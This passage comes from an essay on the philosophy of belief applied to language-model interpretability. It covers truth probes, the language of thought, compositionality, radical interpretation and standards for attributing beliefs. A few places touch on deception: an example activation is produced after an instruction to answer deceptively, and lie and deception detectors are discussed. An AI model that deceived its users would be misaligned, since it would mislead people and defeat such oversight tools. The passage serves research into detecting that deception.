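Fodor held that these sentences belong to a language of thought, which is distinct from English and builds complex sentences out of simpler parts. This would explain how a physical object can reason. Suppose a machine has "Tripoli is in Libya" in its belief box, along with "If Tripoli is in Libya, then Tripoli is in Africa". It can follow the rule "given X and 'if X then Y', add Y" by comparing the shapes of the sentences, without access to their meanings. But the rule works only if the X on its own and the X inside the conditional are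 the same sentence. If the machine uses two different internal sentences that would each be translated as "Tripoli is in Libya", it may never draw the conclusion.

Probing depends on a similar judgement. Each probe output is about one activation, produced by one text. To conclude that the model believes Tripoli is in Libya, a researcher has to treat that activation as one instance of an internal sentence that could occur again, in a paraphrase or another conversation. Even held-out testing requires a rule for when two activations count as the same sentence, because a test statement isn't new if it produces the same internal sentence as a training statement. Researchers usually go by the English wording, which groups the inputs but doesn't show how the network's internal states group together.

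### Four activations, five rules

The earlier example, with its invented two-number activations and the probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, shows how much depends on the rule. The table gives activations for a statement, its paraphrase, its negation, and the statement after an instruction to answer deceptively. For each, it also lists the active units of an imaginary sparse autoencoder and the model's answer when asked "True or false?"

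| Activation | Text | h | w·h + b | Active units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Tripoli is a city in Libya | (2, 1) | 2 | Libya | True |
| Paraphrase | Tripoli is a Libyan city | (3, 1) | 4 | Libya | True |
| Negation | Tripoli is not a city in Libya | (1, 3) | −2 | Libya, negation | False |
| Other prompt | Tripoli is a city in Libya (told to deceive) | (3, 2) | 3 | Libya, deception | False |

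To group activations into internal sentences, we need a rule for when two activations are the same sentence. Five such rules produce four different groupings. To count beliefs, we can say that the model believes a sentence if the probe labels every activation in that sentence's group true.

| Same sentence if they have the same… | Groups | Sentences | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| vector | each on its own | 4 | 3 |
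| set of active units | statement and paraphrase; negation; other prompt | 3 | 2 |
| side of the probe's line | statement, paraphrase and other prompt; negation | 2 | 1 |
| effect on the answer | statement and paraphrase; negation and other prompt | 2 | 1 |
| content | statement, paraphrase and other prompt; negation | 2 | 1 |

The same model therefore has one, two or three beliefs about Tripoli, depending on the rule we use to count them. Even rules that give the same number can differ on which activations express the belief. If we sort activations by which side of the line they fall on, the model still has the belief when it is told to deceive, but if we sort them by their effect on the answer, the activation under that instruction is grouped with the negation. To build a lie detector, we would need to know which way of sorting is right.

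Sorting beliefs by vector divides them too finely. Nearly any change to the prompt changes the vector, so a model would hardly ever have the same belief twice.

Sorting by side of the line is far too coarse, because every statement that the probe labels true would count as the same internal sentence. "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" would be the same sentence as the statement about Tripoli. The line might still mark the edge of the belief box, but something else has to distinguish the sentences inside it.

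Sparse features look more promising because a sentence could activate a distinctive combination of them. But the result depends on which features we count. If we count only the one for Libya, the statement and its negation count as the same sentence. The result also depends on the autoencoder, since different training runs can produce different features. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that researchers use "feature" both for the vehicle and for what it represents, so two activations could share a feature in one sense but not in the other.

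### Why content can't do the sorting

Sorting states by content gives the most natural groups, but it defeats the purpose of the rule, which was to limit the sortings a decoding scheme may use. If the rule is "same content", the interpreter has to assign contents before sorting the states.

Putnam's rock easily satisfies such a rule. Its state A combines the physical states the rock was in during four separate minutes. An interpreter who takes A to mean that Tripoli is in Libya can say that the four minutes belong together because they all have that meaning. Anyone who wants to explain in physical terms how an internal symbol gets its content faces the same problem. Rupert (1998), in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria for terms*, points out that they can't begin by identifying the symbol by its content, because this would beg the question.

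A causal theory of content doesn't obviously help. On a simple version, a symbol means "horse" because horses cause it. But on a dark evening a cow might cause it too, so the theory seems to imply that the symbol means "horse or cow". Fodor replied that cows cause the symbol only because horses do, while horses would still cause it if cows never did. This may explain why the symbol means "horse". But the reply depends on what causes a symbol to occur under various conditions, so to apply it to a network, researchers must first decide which activations are occurrences of the same symbol.

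### Ways of identifying a symbol

In 1983, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that any theory like Fodor's needs a workable account of what it means for two people who speak different languages to have the same internal sentence. Philosophers still haven't agreed on one. *LOT, CTM, and the elephant in the room* (Schneider, 2009) says that the language-of-thought programme has yet to provide a plausible conception of a mental symbol.

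One option is to identify internal sentences by their physical properties, as we identify a printed letter by its shape. Aydede sets this aside because two people who believe that snow is white are extremely unlikely to have physically matching brain states. The option is more plausible for language models, since two copies of a model compute the same vector from the same text, apart from rounding. But if we train one copy further, its vectors will change, and this rule would then imply that the two copies no longer share any sentences.

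Another option is to identify a symbol by its causal relations to sensory input, other symbols and basic movements. This avoids the circle because it doesn't mention content. Schneider goes furthest in this direction and, according to *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, holds that a symbol's total computational role makes it the symbol it is. The usual objection is that people then can't share symbols, because someone who knows one extra fact about Libya will use the symbol for Libya in slightly different inferences. Schneider replies that psychology also has laws about contents, which don't require people to have the same symbols. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Language of Thought* describes the resulting position, in which computational role distinguishes symbols from one another and their relations to things in the world give them their content.

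In a neural network, classifying internal sentences by their total role distinguishes nearly as many of them as classifying them by their activation vectors. Even a small difference between two activations will usually change the probability of some later token slightly. We could consider only the important effects, such as those on answers about Libya, but we would be choosing them because we already think we know what the sentence is about.

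In a passage that Aydede quotes, Fodor says that two vehicles are of different types if they differ in syntax or express different propositions, and that differences in causal role alone don't count. He needed the syntactic criterion because of cases like that of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, not knowing that they were the same person. If content consists only of what the words refer to, "I will marry Jocasta" and "I will marry my mother" have the same content, but Oedipus would act very differently on each. Aydede argues that Fodor has to appeal to the functional roles of symbols to explain what makes them differ in syntax. Fodor then faces the same problem about sharing that he had raised against functional theories of meaning.

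Aydede concludes that psychological explanation needs semantic sorting, because only content can identify the beliefs that different people share. This is convincing for comparisons between people, and it probably applies to comparisons between models too. But a researcher probing a single fixed model only has to compare states within that model, which doesn't require knowing their content. They could, for instance, swap the activation for a statement with the activation for a paraphrase of it, try many continuations, and count the two activations as the same internal sentence if the output probabilities stay within a set tolerance. The number of beliefs then depends on the tolerance, but the researcher can at least fix it before assigning any contents.

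Rupert proposes using dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's states change over time, to identify representations. He argues that our most basic representations emerge from causal interactions with our surroundings, and that this history can help determine what they refer to. For a neural network, this would mean studying how training formed a group of states before asking what the group means.

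### Does structure help?

The rules above treat each sentence as a single unit, but Fodor's sentences have parts. If a network used the same vehicle for "Tripoli" in a thousand sentences, an interpreter would have to give that vehicle one interpretation across all of them, instead of interpreting each sentence separately. This constraint seems likely to rule out gerrymandered schemes. Chalmers divided an automaton's states into parts for much the same reason.

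The usual requirement is that a scheme be compositional, meaning that the content of a whole depends only on the contents of its parts and how they combine. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, states it as follows. A meaning function m is compositional if, for every way F of combining expressions, there is some function G such that

$$m\big(F(a_1,\dots,a_k)\big)=G\big(m(a_1),\dots,m(a_k)\big)$$

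It follows that replacing a part with another that has the same meaning can't change the meaning of the whole.

Janssen's *Compositionality* gives an example where this fails. Suppose we build numerals by writing a digit in front of an existing numeral. The numerals 7 and 007 have the same meaning, but if we write 2 in front of them, we get 27 and 2007. No function G can produce both results from the same inputs. If we instead build numerals by adding each new digit at the end, G(n, d) = 10n + d always works. The numerals and their meanings stay the same, and only the choice of parts changes.

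With enough freedom of this kind, the requirement excludes almost nothing. Janssen proves that for any language whose sentences a computer can list, and any computable assignment of meanings to them, there is a grammar that makes the assignment compositional. In the proof, the grammar builds each sentence with an extra # at the end, and the "meaning" of each string is the string itself until the last step. The last rule then removes the #, and the matching semantic rule replaces the string with the meaning assigned to the sentence. That last step does the same thing as the encyclopaedia decoder, which identifies a sentence and looks it up.

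The logician Johan van Benthem reached a similar conclusion without changing the grammar. If each expression can be built from basic words in only one way, we can give the words any meanings we like, choose any operation on meanings for each grammatical rule, and extend the result to every sentence in exactly one way. Van Benthem, as quoted by Westerståhl, summarises the general outcome as "anything goes". Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proves another result of this kind by giving each expression a new, more complicated meaning from which we can recover the old one.

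Westerståhl shows that a one-line construction works just as well. It defines the new meaning of an expression a as the pair ⟨a, m(a)⟩, where m(a) is the old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so there are no synonyms whose substitution could cause a problem. The same construction works for a lossless layer of a network, where we could define the content of each activation as the activation paired with any label we choose.

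Westerståhl doesn't conclude that compositionality is empty, because he thinks these constructions avoid the real problem, which arises when the grammar and the meanings of some complex expressions are already fixed. For example, "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but only the first can naturally be followed by "He whistles", with "he" referring to that man. Anyone who takes the meaning of a sentence to be the circumstances in which it is true has to explain this difference, and van Benthem's method can't remove it. Janssen also denies that the principle is empty, because his proof starts from a complete assignment of meanings, and producing that assignment is the hard part. Zadrozny finds that the requirement regains some force if the meaning function must come from a restricted class,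 much as a held-out test is more informative when the probe is simple.

On this view, the parts of a network's internal sentences have to come from the network itself. Suppose researchers replace the component that supposedly represents "Tripoli" with the one for "Rome", and the model's behaviour changes appropriately across many sentences that they didn't use to find the components. This would be good evidence against a scheme that looks up whole sentences. It wouldn't settle what the components refer to, because Putnam's permuted interpretation of "Tripoli" was also compositional.

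### Two small networks and no separate beliefs

A network may also store what it knows in a way that leaves no separate sentences to identify. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works like certain neural networks, beliefs do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues started from how we ordinarily think about belief. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau suspects that the butler is lying, and he may have inferred this from his belief that the village hotel is closed or from his belief that the morning train is out of service. We assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, even if he has long held both. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the assumption that beliefs are separate states with contents,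 and that one can be active while another is inactive.

They then trained a network to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

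No single part of this network stores "Dogs have fur", because every judgement draws on many weights that also contribute to other judgements. Ramsey and colleagues say it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network used one stored proposition rather than another. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition. Countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, as these two do, but the researchers think such networks have nothing relevant in common that we could call the belief.

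One reply is that the beliefs are in the activations. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, while a network has only one such pattern at a time. Another possible reply is that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They answer that the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so we still can't say that one disposition was active in a given inference and another wasn't.

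In this example, the network's output unit works just like a linear truth probe on the four hidden units. So a linear probe could classify all 16 propositions correctly even if Ramsey and colleagues are right that the network has no separate beliefs.

Their conclusion is conditional, and they take no position on whether human memory works this way. They concede that a network might store propositions separately in some hidden way, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they could reasonably say that the burden of proof was on their opponents. Since then, researchers have found variables that can't be seen in individual units, as Geiger and colleagues did in the same/different network by rotating its activation space. But these variables are in the activations, and the argument is strongest for beliefs stored in the weights.

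Distributed storage may also be compatible with a looser kind of internal sentence. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that evidence about the brain rules out a language of thought that works like digital computer code. He thinks it supports a version in which some neural representations share part of the structure of natural language but encode information nondigitally.

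### What Anna thinks and what is so

Language models can also take information from a prompt, and in this case researchers have found separate parts that they can manipulate. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search with linear maps to look for the part of the activation that controls the answer.

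At the answer token, they found a small subspace (a set of directions) that holds the colour, which they call a value slot. Copying its contents from a run where the answer was "red" into one where it was "blue" changed the answer to "red". They then tested whether a slot found using questions about Anna's belief could also control answers about reality, and vice versa. A transfer of 1 would mean the slot controlled the other kind of answer as fully as its own.

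| Model | Correct about belief | Correct about reality | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

A randomly chosen subspace scored 0.03. The slot therefore holds "blue" in much the same way whether blue is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its actual colour. Another experiment compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. In models without instruction training, a slot found using either kind had 74 to 97% as much control over the other kind.

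Steele and colleagues found the difference between belief and reality in other subspaces, which they call routers, at the end of the question. To test them, they took a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour and copied a small part of its activation into an unmarked question, "The cup is", which the models normally complete with the true colour. If the copied part had carried a colour, the models would have given the other object's colour, but in every case they gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be. A second router switched answers from belief to reality just as reliably. Using either router for the other's job recovered at most 16% of the effect in the main experiments.

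These results hold up better than the mapping for carrying the one in addition, which Llama turned out not to need. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The evidence is limited, though, because the texts followed a few templates and one further check on the copying method failed on the Qwen models.

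In one Qwen model, a linear probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses in layers 1 to 28, but the slot that controlled the answer did not distinguish them. A probe would therefore have given a misleading picture of where the separation happens.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how such information reaches the answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. The model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, a marker roughly like "first" or "second", and keeps the IDs for each combination together. When asked what a character believes, the model first retrieves the ID of the right state, then uses it to retrieve the word for that state. Prakash and colleagues call these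 steps lookbacks. If the story says that one character can see another, the model creates a further ID and uses it to update what the observer believes.

An ordering ID is close to what a representationalist wants from a symbol, because we can identify it without knowing its content. But the ID for the second state might stand for "coffee" in one story and "tea" in another, so two occurrences of the same ID needn't mean the same thing, just as "the latter" can refer to different things in different texts.

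Together, these studies are good evidence that real models can separate content from the perspective they report it from, which is part of the belief-box picture. But both studies concern beliefs that a model attributes to characters, and neither shows that the model has a belief box of its own. The "reality" in the cup example is only what the prompt says is true, and a model could complete the sentence correctly without accepting anything about a cup. Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether these states count as beliefs. The slot they describe also holds a colour rather than a whole sentence. And the router selects the perspective when the model answers, whereas Fodor's believer has the sentence in the belief box all along.

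### Agents that keep notes in English

Some AI systems do store sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a program that records observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each agent has a file called a memory stream. The program uses the language model to pick out memories that matter to the agent's situation, and then to form a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party.

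Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a declarative sentence in its memory stream with the content that P. For a desire, it is a sentence of the form "You desire that P". We can therefore read both the content and the attitude in the text. The vehicles are also easy to identify, since two notes are the same sentence if they consist of the same characters in the same order. We can delete one note and leave the others alone, as when Henry forgets only where his keys are. We can also at least partly answer the question about Clouseau by checking the program's records to see which notes it gave the model before a decision.

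If we count beliefs by exact wording, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Tripoli is a Libyan city" are still two beliefs. The agent also has information outside its notes. If we delete both notes and ask where Tripoli is, the agent will probably still say Libya, because the language model learned that in training and stores it somewhere in its weights.

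## The view that beliefs are assigned to the whole system

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of it as a whole, so a belief may not be any single part of the system. Suppose an agent has lost both of its notes about Tripoli but still says that the city is in Libya, looks for flights to Libya and warns a traveller about Libyan visas. Interpretationists would say that it still believes Tripoli is in Libya, wherever it stores the information.

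This gives them their own answer to the triviality argument. An interpreter who assigns a belief about Tripoli to Putnam's rock also has to say what the rock wants, and why something with that belief and that desire would behave as the rock does. The rock's behavior does fit an interpretation on which it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but this interpretation predicts nothing beyond what we can predict from knowing that rocks don't move by themselves.

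### Solving for Karl

Donald Davidson developed the view in the 1970s by imagining an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, and when. But someone who accepts "Es regnet" on a dry day may be wrong about the weather or may mean something else by the words. Davidson argued in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) that the interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together. To get started, she has to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity.

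Lewis (1974) gave the problem its best-known form in "Radical Interpretation", a reply to Davidson. Lewis supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the mass and charge of each of his particles, his physical history, and how his states would have differed in other circumstances. We must work out from this what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's can also use facts about Karl's internal states. Neural network researchers are in nearly the position Lewis imagined, because they can read every activation and rerun the network after changing any of them.

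Lewis required an interpretation to make Karl's behaviour rational, meaning that Karl does what best serves his desires given his beliefs. This requirement alone doesn't determine what Karl believes. If he takes an umbrella, for example, two interpretations could both make his action rational while giving him different beliefs about rain and different values for each outcome.

| Interpretation | Chance of rain | Umbrella: rain / dry | No umbrella: rain / dry | Expected value with umbrella | Expected value without |
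|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl expects rain | 80% | 5 / 4 | 0 / 8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Karl expects a dry day | 20% | 20 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Under the second interpretation, Karl thinks rain is unlikely but cares four times as much about what happens if it comes, and only a quarter as much about what happens if it doesn't. The same trick works for any probabilities p and q that don't rule out any kind of weather. If u(a, s) is the value of action a in weather s, then

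$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the new value. Every action keeps its expected value, so the two interpretations predict the same choices. Showing Karl a weather forecast wouldn't help tell them apart, because he would revise his probabilities in corresponding ways under both.

Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so an interpreter needs some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe. Lewis's version of the principle of charity supplies one. It tells us to give Karl, the person we are interpreting, roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place. If he has just read a forecast of heavy rain, we should say that he expects rain.

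### Natural properties

Charity doesn't exclude Putnam's permuted interpretations, since they make the same sentences true. In response, Lewis added a constraint in the early 1980s. He held that some classes, such as the class of green things, are objectively more natural than others, such as the class of grue things. The best interpretation balances making what people say true against giving their words natural referents. An interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries in some possible worlds and to other things in others does badly on naturalness.

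Lewis defended this proposal in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Putnam could object that "natural" is just another word to reinterpret. Lewis replied that the constraint applies to interpretations directly, whatever we take the word "natural" to mean. According to *Lewis on magnetism*, the constraint is meant to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true. Without it, Putnam could argue that an ideal theory can't be false.

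The obvious objection is that nobody can test whether a class is natural. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes the distinction between natural and unnatural classes as "more-or-less primitive", meaning Lewis didn't derive it from anything simpler. He defended it on the grounds that philosophers need it for many other purposes. Williams (2005) agrees that the constraint isn't an ad hoc repair, but argues that it has severe limitations.

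One of these limitations is that naturalness is hard to measure. We might count a property as more natural the shorter its definition is in the basic vocabulary of physics. A definition of "cat" in terms of particles would be very long. But any consistent theory also has an interpretation on which it is about numbers, and the definitions in arithmetic may be much shorter. On this measure, someone talking about cats might be best interpreted as talking about numbers, a problem Williams (2007) raises against Lewis. A defender can reply that we should compare only definitions in the same basic vocabulary, but then someone has to choose the vocabulary.

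For probes, the constraint gives us a reason to prefer "true" to the most contrived rivals, such as "datatrue", the property of being either true and in the researchers' dataset or false and outside it. But we can't use it to determine whether Othello-GPT represents a disc on e4 or on d5, because the rotation that exchanges those squares leaves every property as natural as before. It also doesn't clearly favour "true" over "widely believed", and we are unlikely to learn from physics which of those is more natural.

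### Keeping a log of a system's attitudes

In 2025, Chalmers turned Lewis's problem into a research programme for AI, which he calls propositional interpretability. Its aim is to explain what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Listing the concepts active in a system isn't enough, since "kill" and "humans" could be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

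Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, which means building a system that records another system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list of beliefs would be endless. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes were reasons for which others.

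To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

If we had a complete theory of what gives internal states their content, we could in principle work out the log from a full description of a system's computations and surroundings, but no such theory exists. Chalmers divides the main theories into those based on information, where a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, and those based on use, where a state represents what it helps the system deal with. Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate, so many theorists now combine the two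 approaches.

On many theories, the content of a belief depends on the believer's environment. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the oceans looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, and argued that people there don't mean water by "water". If he is right, logging a model's beliefs about water requires facts from outside the network. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" is usually enough.

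Probes fall well short of thought logging. They mainly detect information in the network, although interventions can add evidence about how the network uses it. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so they can't find a belief nobody thought to look for. They also need to know when each proposition is true. It is unclear how to train a probe for goals without independent evidence of what the system's goals are.

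Chalmers sees some progress in work by Feng and colleagues. They trained one probe to find names in a short text and another to find countries, then used a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without separate training for each. The method still covers only a few kinds of fact. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, and sometimes goals and probabilities. But Chalmers notes that this reasoning is often unfaithful to the internal process and leaves much of it out.

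### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on the same philosophical tradition but look for belief in an internal state. They argue that the usual behavioural methods for measuring belief don't work well on language models. Economists can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about being paid.

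They propose four standards for judging whether a decoded state is belief-like. The first three examples of excluded decodings below are simplified cases.

| Standard | What it requires | Main reason | A decoding it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels on settled claims that the model should know | True beliefs should help explain the model's success | "Concerns geography", read as "true" |
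| Coherence | Consistent labels, including for rephrased and combined sentences | Superficial wording shouldn't change the belief we measure | One that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" but rejects "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same decoding scheme for every subject | Researchers can then read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers | One that reads a direction as "true" for cities and "false" for plants |
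| Use | The model uses the state as a belief when producing its output | Beliefs guide action | One that reads a component with no effect on the output |

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy standard is a form of charity, and like Davidson's it applies only to suitable questions. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy for later. Similarly, "humans have free will" doesn't belong in a test set for a truth probe. Lewis's charity allowed for reasonable mistakes, since he thought we should ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer truth because it is easier to check. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after training on most of the internet.

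Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But a coherent decoding can still be wrong about nearly everything. A decoding could label every sentence by whether it is true in a possible world where Tripoli is in Tunisia. The labels would be consistent, but they wouldn't be a good guide to what a model believes about the actual world.

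Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a requirement of convenience. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them. The standard can also change as methods improve. If a model first evaluates "A" and "B" and only later evaluates "A and B", a method that specified which layer to read for each sentence would still count as uniform. An interpretationist has no reason to expect uniformity, since different internal arrangements could produce the same overall behaviour.

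Use is the hardest standard to test. True beliefs help both a model that tries to inform people and one that tries to deceive them, but the two behave very differently.

### What the labels already supply

The standards are less independent than they appear. Researchers usually train truth probes on labels they have already checked. True sentences are consistent with one another, so a probe that reproduces the labels perfectly on a set of sentences is also coherent on that set. If the set covers many subjects, the probe will look uniform too. The encyclopaedia decoder meets all three standards on any lossless layer, including one in an untrained network.

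Restricting researchers to simple probes rules out the encyclopaedia decoder, but most of the remaining evidence about belief has to come from how the model uses its activations. A careless test won't provide that evidence. Suppose we replace the activation for "Tripoli is in Libya" with the one for "Tripoli is in Tunisia". The encyclopaedia decoder's output changes from true to false, and a competent model's answer changes too. But we have changed which sentence the model is processing, so the result doesn't show whether the model marks sentences as true.

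A better test keeps the sentence the same and changes only the feature that supposedly marks it as true. In Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, if the change only made the model more likely to write "False", we would not expect it to switch its recommendation to the newspaper.

The other important evidence comes from the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and has no reason to lie about the other 100. We can compare two hypothetical probes.

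| Probe | Correct where the model is right (of 900) | Correct where the model is wrong (of 100) | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 890 | 90 | 98% | 90% |
| B | 890 | 10 | 90% | 98% |

Probe B is the better candidate for a measure of belief, even though probe A is more accurate, because a belief decoder should report the model's mistakes as the model makes them. Probe A may have found information that the model doesn't use. The model may also know the right answers but be unable to express them, so researchers would need to test what effects the decoded states have. Probe B might only be detecting what the model is about to say. To rule this out, researchers could instruct the model to answer falsely and check that B's output doesn't follow the false answers.

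Unlike Harding, Herrmann and Levinstein don't list the possibility of error as a separate standard. They say that any representation of truth could assign the wrong truth value, and they plan to deal with systematically false beliefs once researchers have a reliable method for true ones. Starting with true beliefs makes sense because researchers need some cases they can label with confidence, but it postpones the cases that best distinguish the model's beliefs from the researchers' own.

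### Applying all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the main vector that passes from layer to layer and to the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism.

| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensitivity to truth | Strong in large models |
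| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and tests across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Truth directions in different domains | Consistent after training on diverse data |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probe's direction | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing attitudes to language models on some philosophical accounts. These accounts include minimal functionalism, a relatively undemanding version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

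The finding about use deserves the most weight, because a probe can't get it from its labels. Even so, a reliable change in behaviour could also come from a state that mainly promotes certain words, and the umbrella example shows that a belief's effects should be much more specific. The finding about uniformity is weaker, because training a probe on many subjects at once favours whatever direction works for all of them. Such a direction does exist in the model, but the model may not rely on it for every subject. The finding that coherence was only moderate may be the most informative, since a probe that had simply found the truth would have been more coherent.

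In another study, the researchers say that their probes can't show whether a decoded belief affects a model's predictions at all. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two fine-tuned models, BayesLM and OracleLM, with the model they started from. The researchers trained some probes to recover the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold before and after feedback, and others to recover the resulting choices. The decoded choices matched the ideal ones 87% of the time for BayesLM, 71% for OracleLM and 37% for the starting model. Models whose choices were easier to decode also behaved more like the ideal reasoner, but the same wasn't true of models whose beliefs were easier to decode.

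### Believing and accepting

Even a state that met all four standards might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that it could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it.

For example, a builder may believe that a job will probably cost £10,000 but accept a figure of £13,000 when planning it, because running out of money halfway through would be a disaster. The higher figure fits with the rest of the budget and may guide many decisions. But if a rich client promises to cover any overspend, the builder can go back to planning with £10,000 without learning anything new about the cost. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and should stay the same across contexts.

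Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Training labels record whether each statement is true, and either state could match them. Designing a dataset that separated the two would be a research project in itself.

Their argument still allows probes to help test for belief. Researchers could ask a model to plan a building job, change the penalty for overspending while keeping the evidence about costs the same, and see whether the probe's output changes. But most of the evidence about belief would come from comparing situations, not from the probe's output in any one of them. The result might also be hard to interpret. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different beliefs, and on that view a change in the output would be compatible with belief. Changing only the stakes would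 help, but a model might treat a severe penalty as evidence that the risk is high.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with behaviour in many kinds of conversation, varying the training and system instructions, the prompts, the tools available to the model and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. They set aside whether models have mental states in the traditional sense, and don't reject work on internal mechanisms.

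Their best example of how behaviour can guide that work comes from research on electric fish. These fish sense objects through distortions in the electric fields they produce. Scientists had applied signals across the whole body to study how the fish avoid jamming one another's fields. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals. They then applied localised signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

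Smith and colleagues, who study deception detectors, take a similarly practical view of belief. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

Interpretationists give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent could use this pattern to predict the program's play. But the program may find every such move by searching through possible continuations, without any internal feature for discovered attacks. A probe would then have nothing to find, even though the opponent's predictions would still be good. So if a probe fails to find a belief, interpretationists don't have to conclude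 that the model lacks it.

### Do attributed beliefs predict decisions?

If having a belief means being predictable in the right way, researchers can test for it directly. Smolin and Wilder's study does this. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief, z. In the medical cases, z is the model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease.

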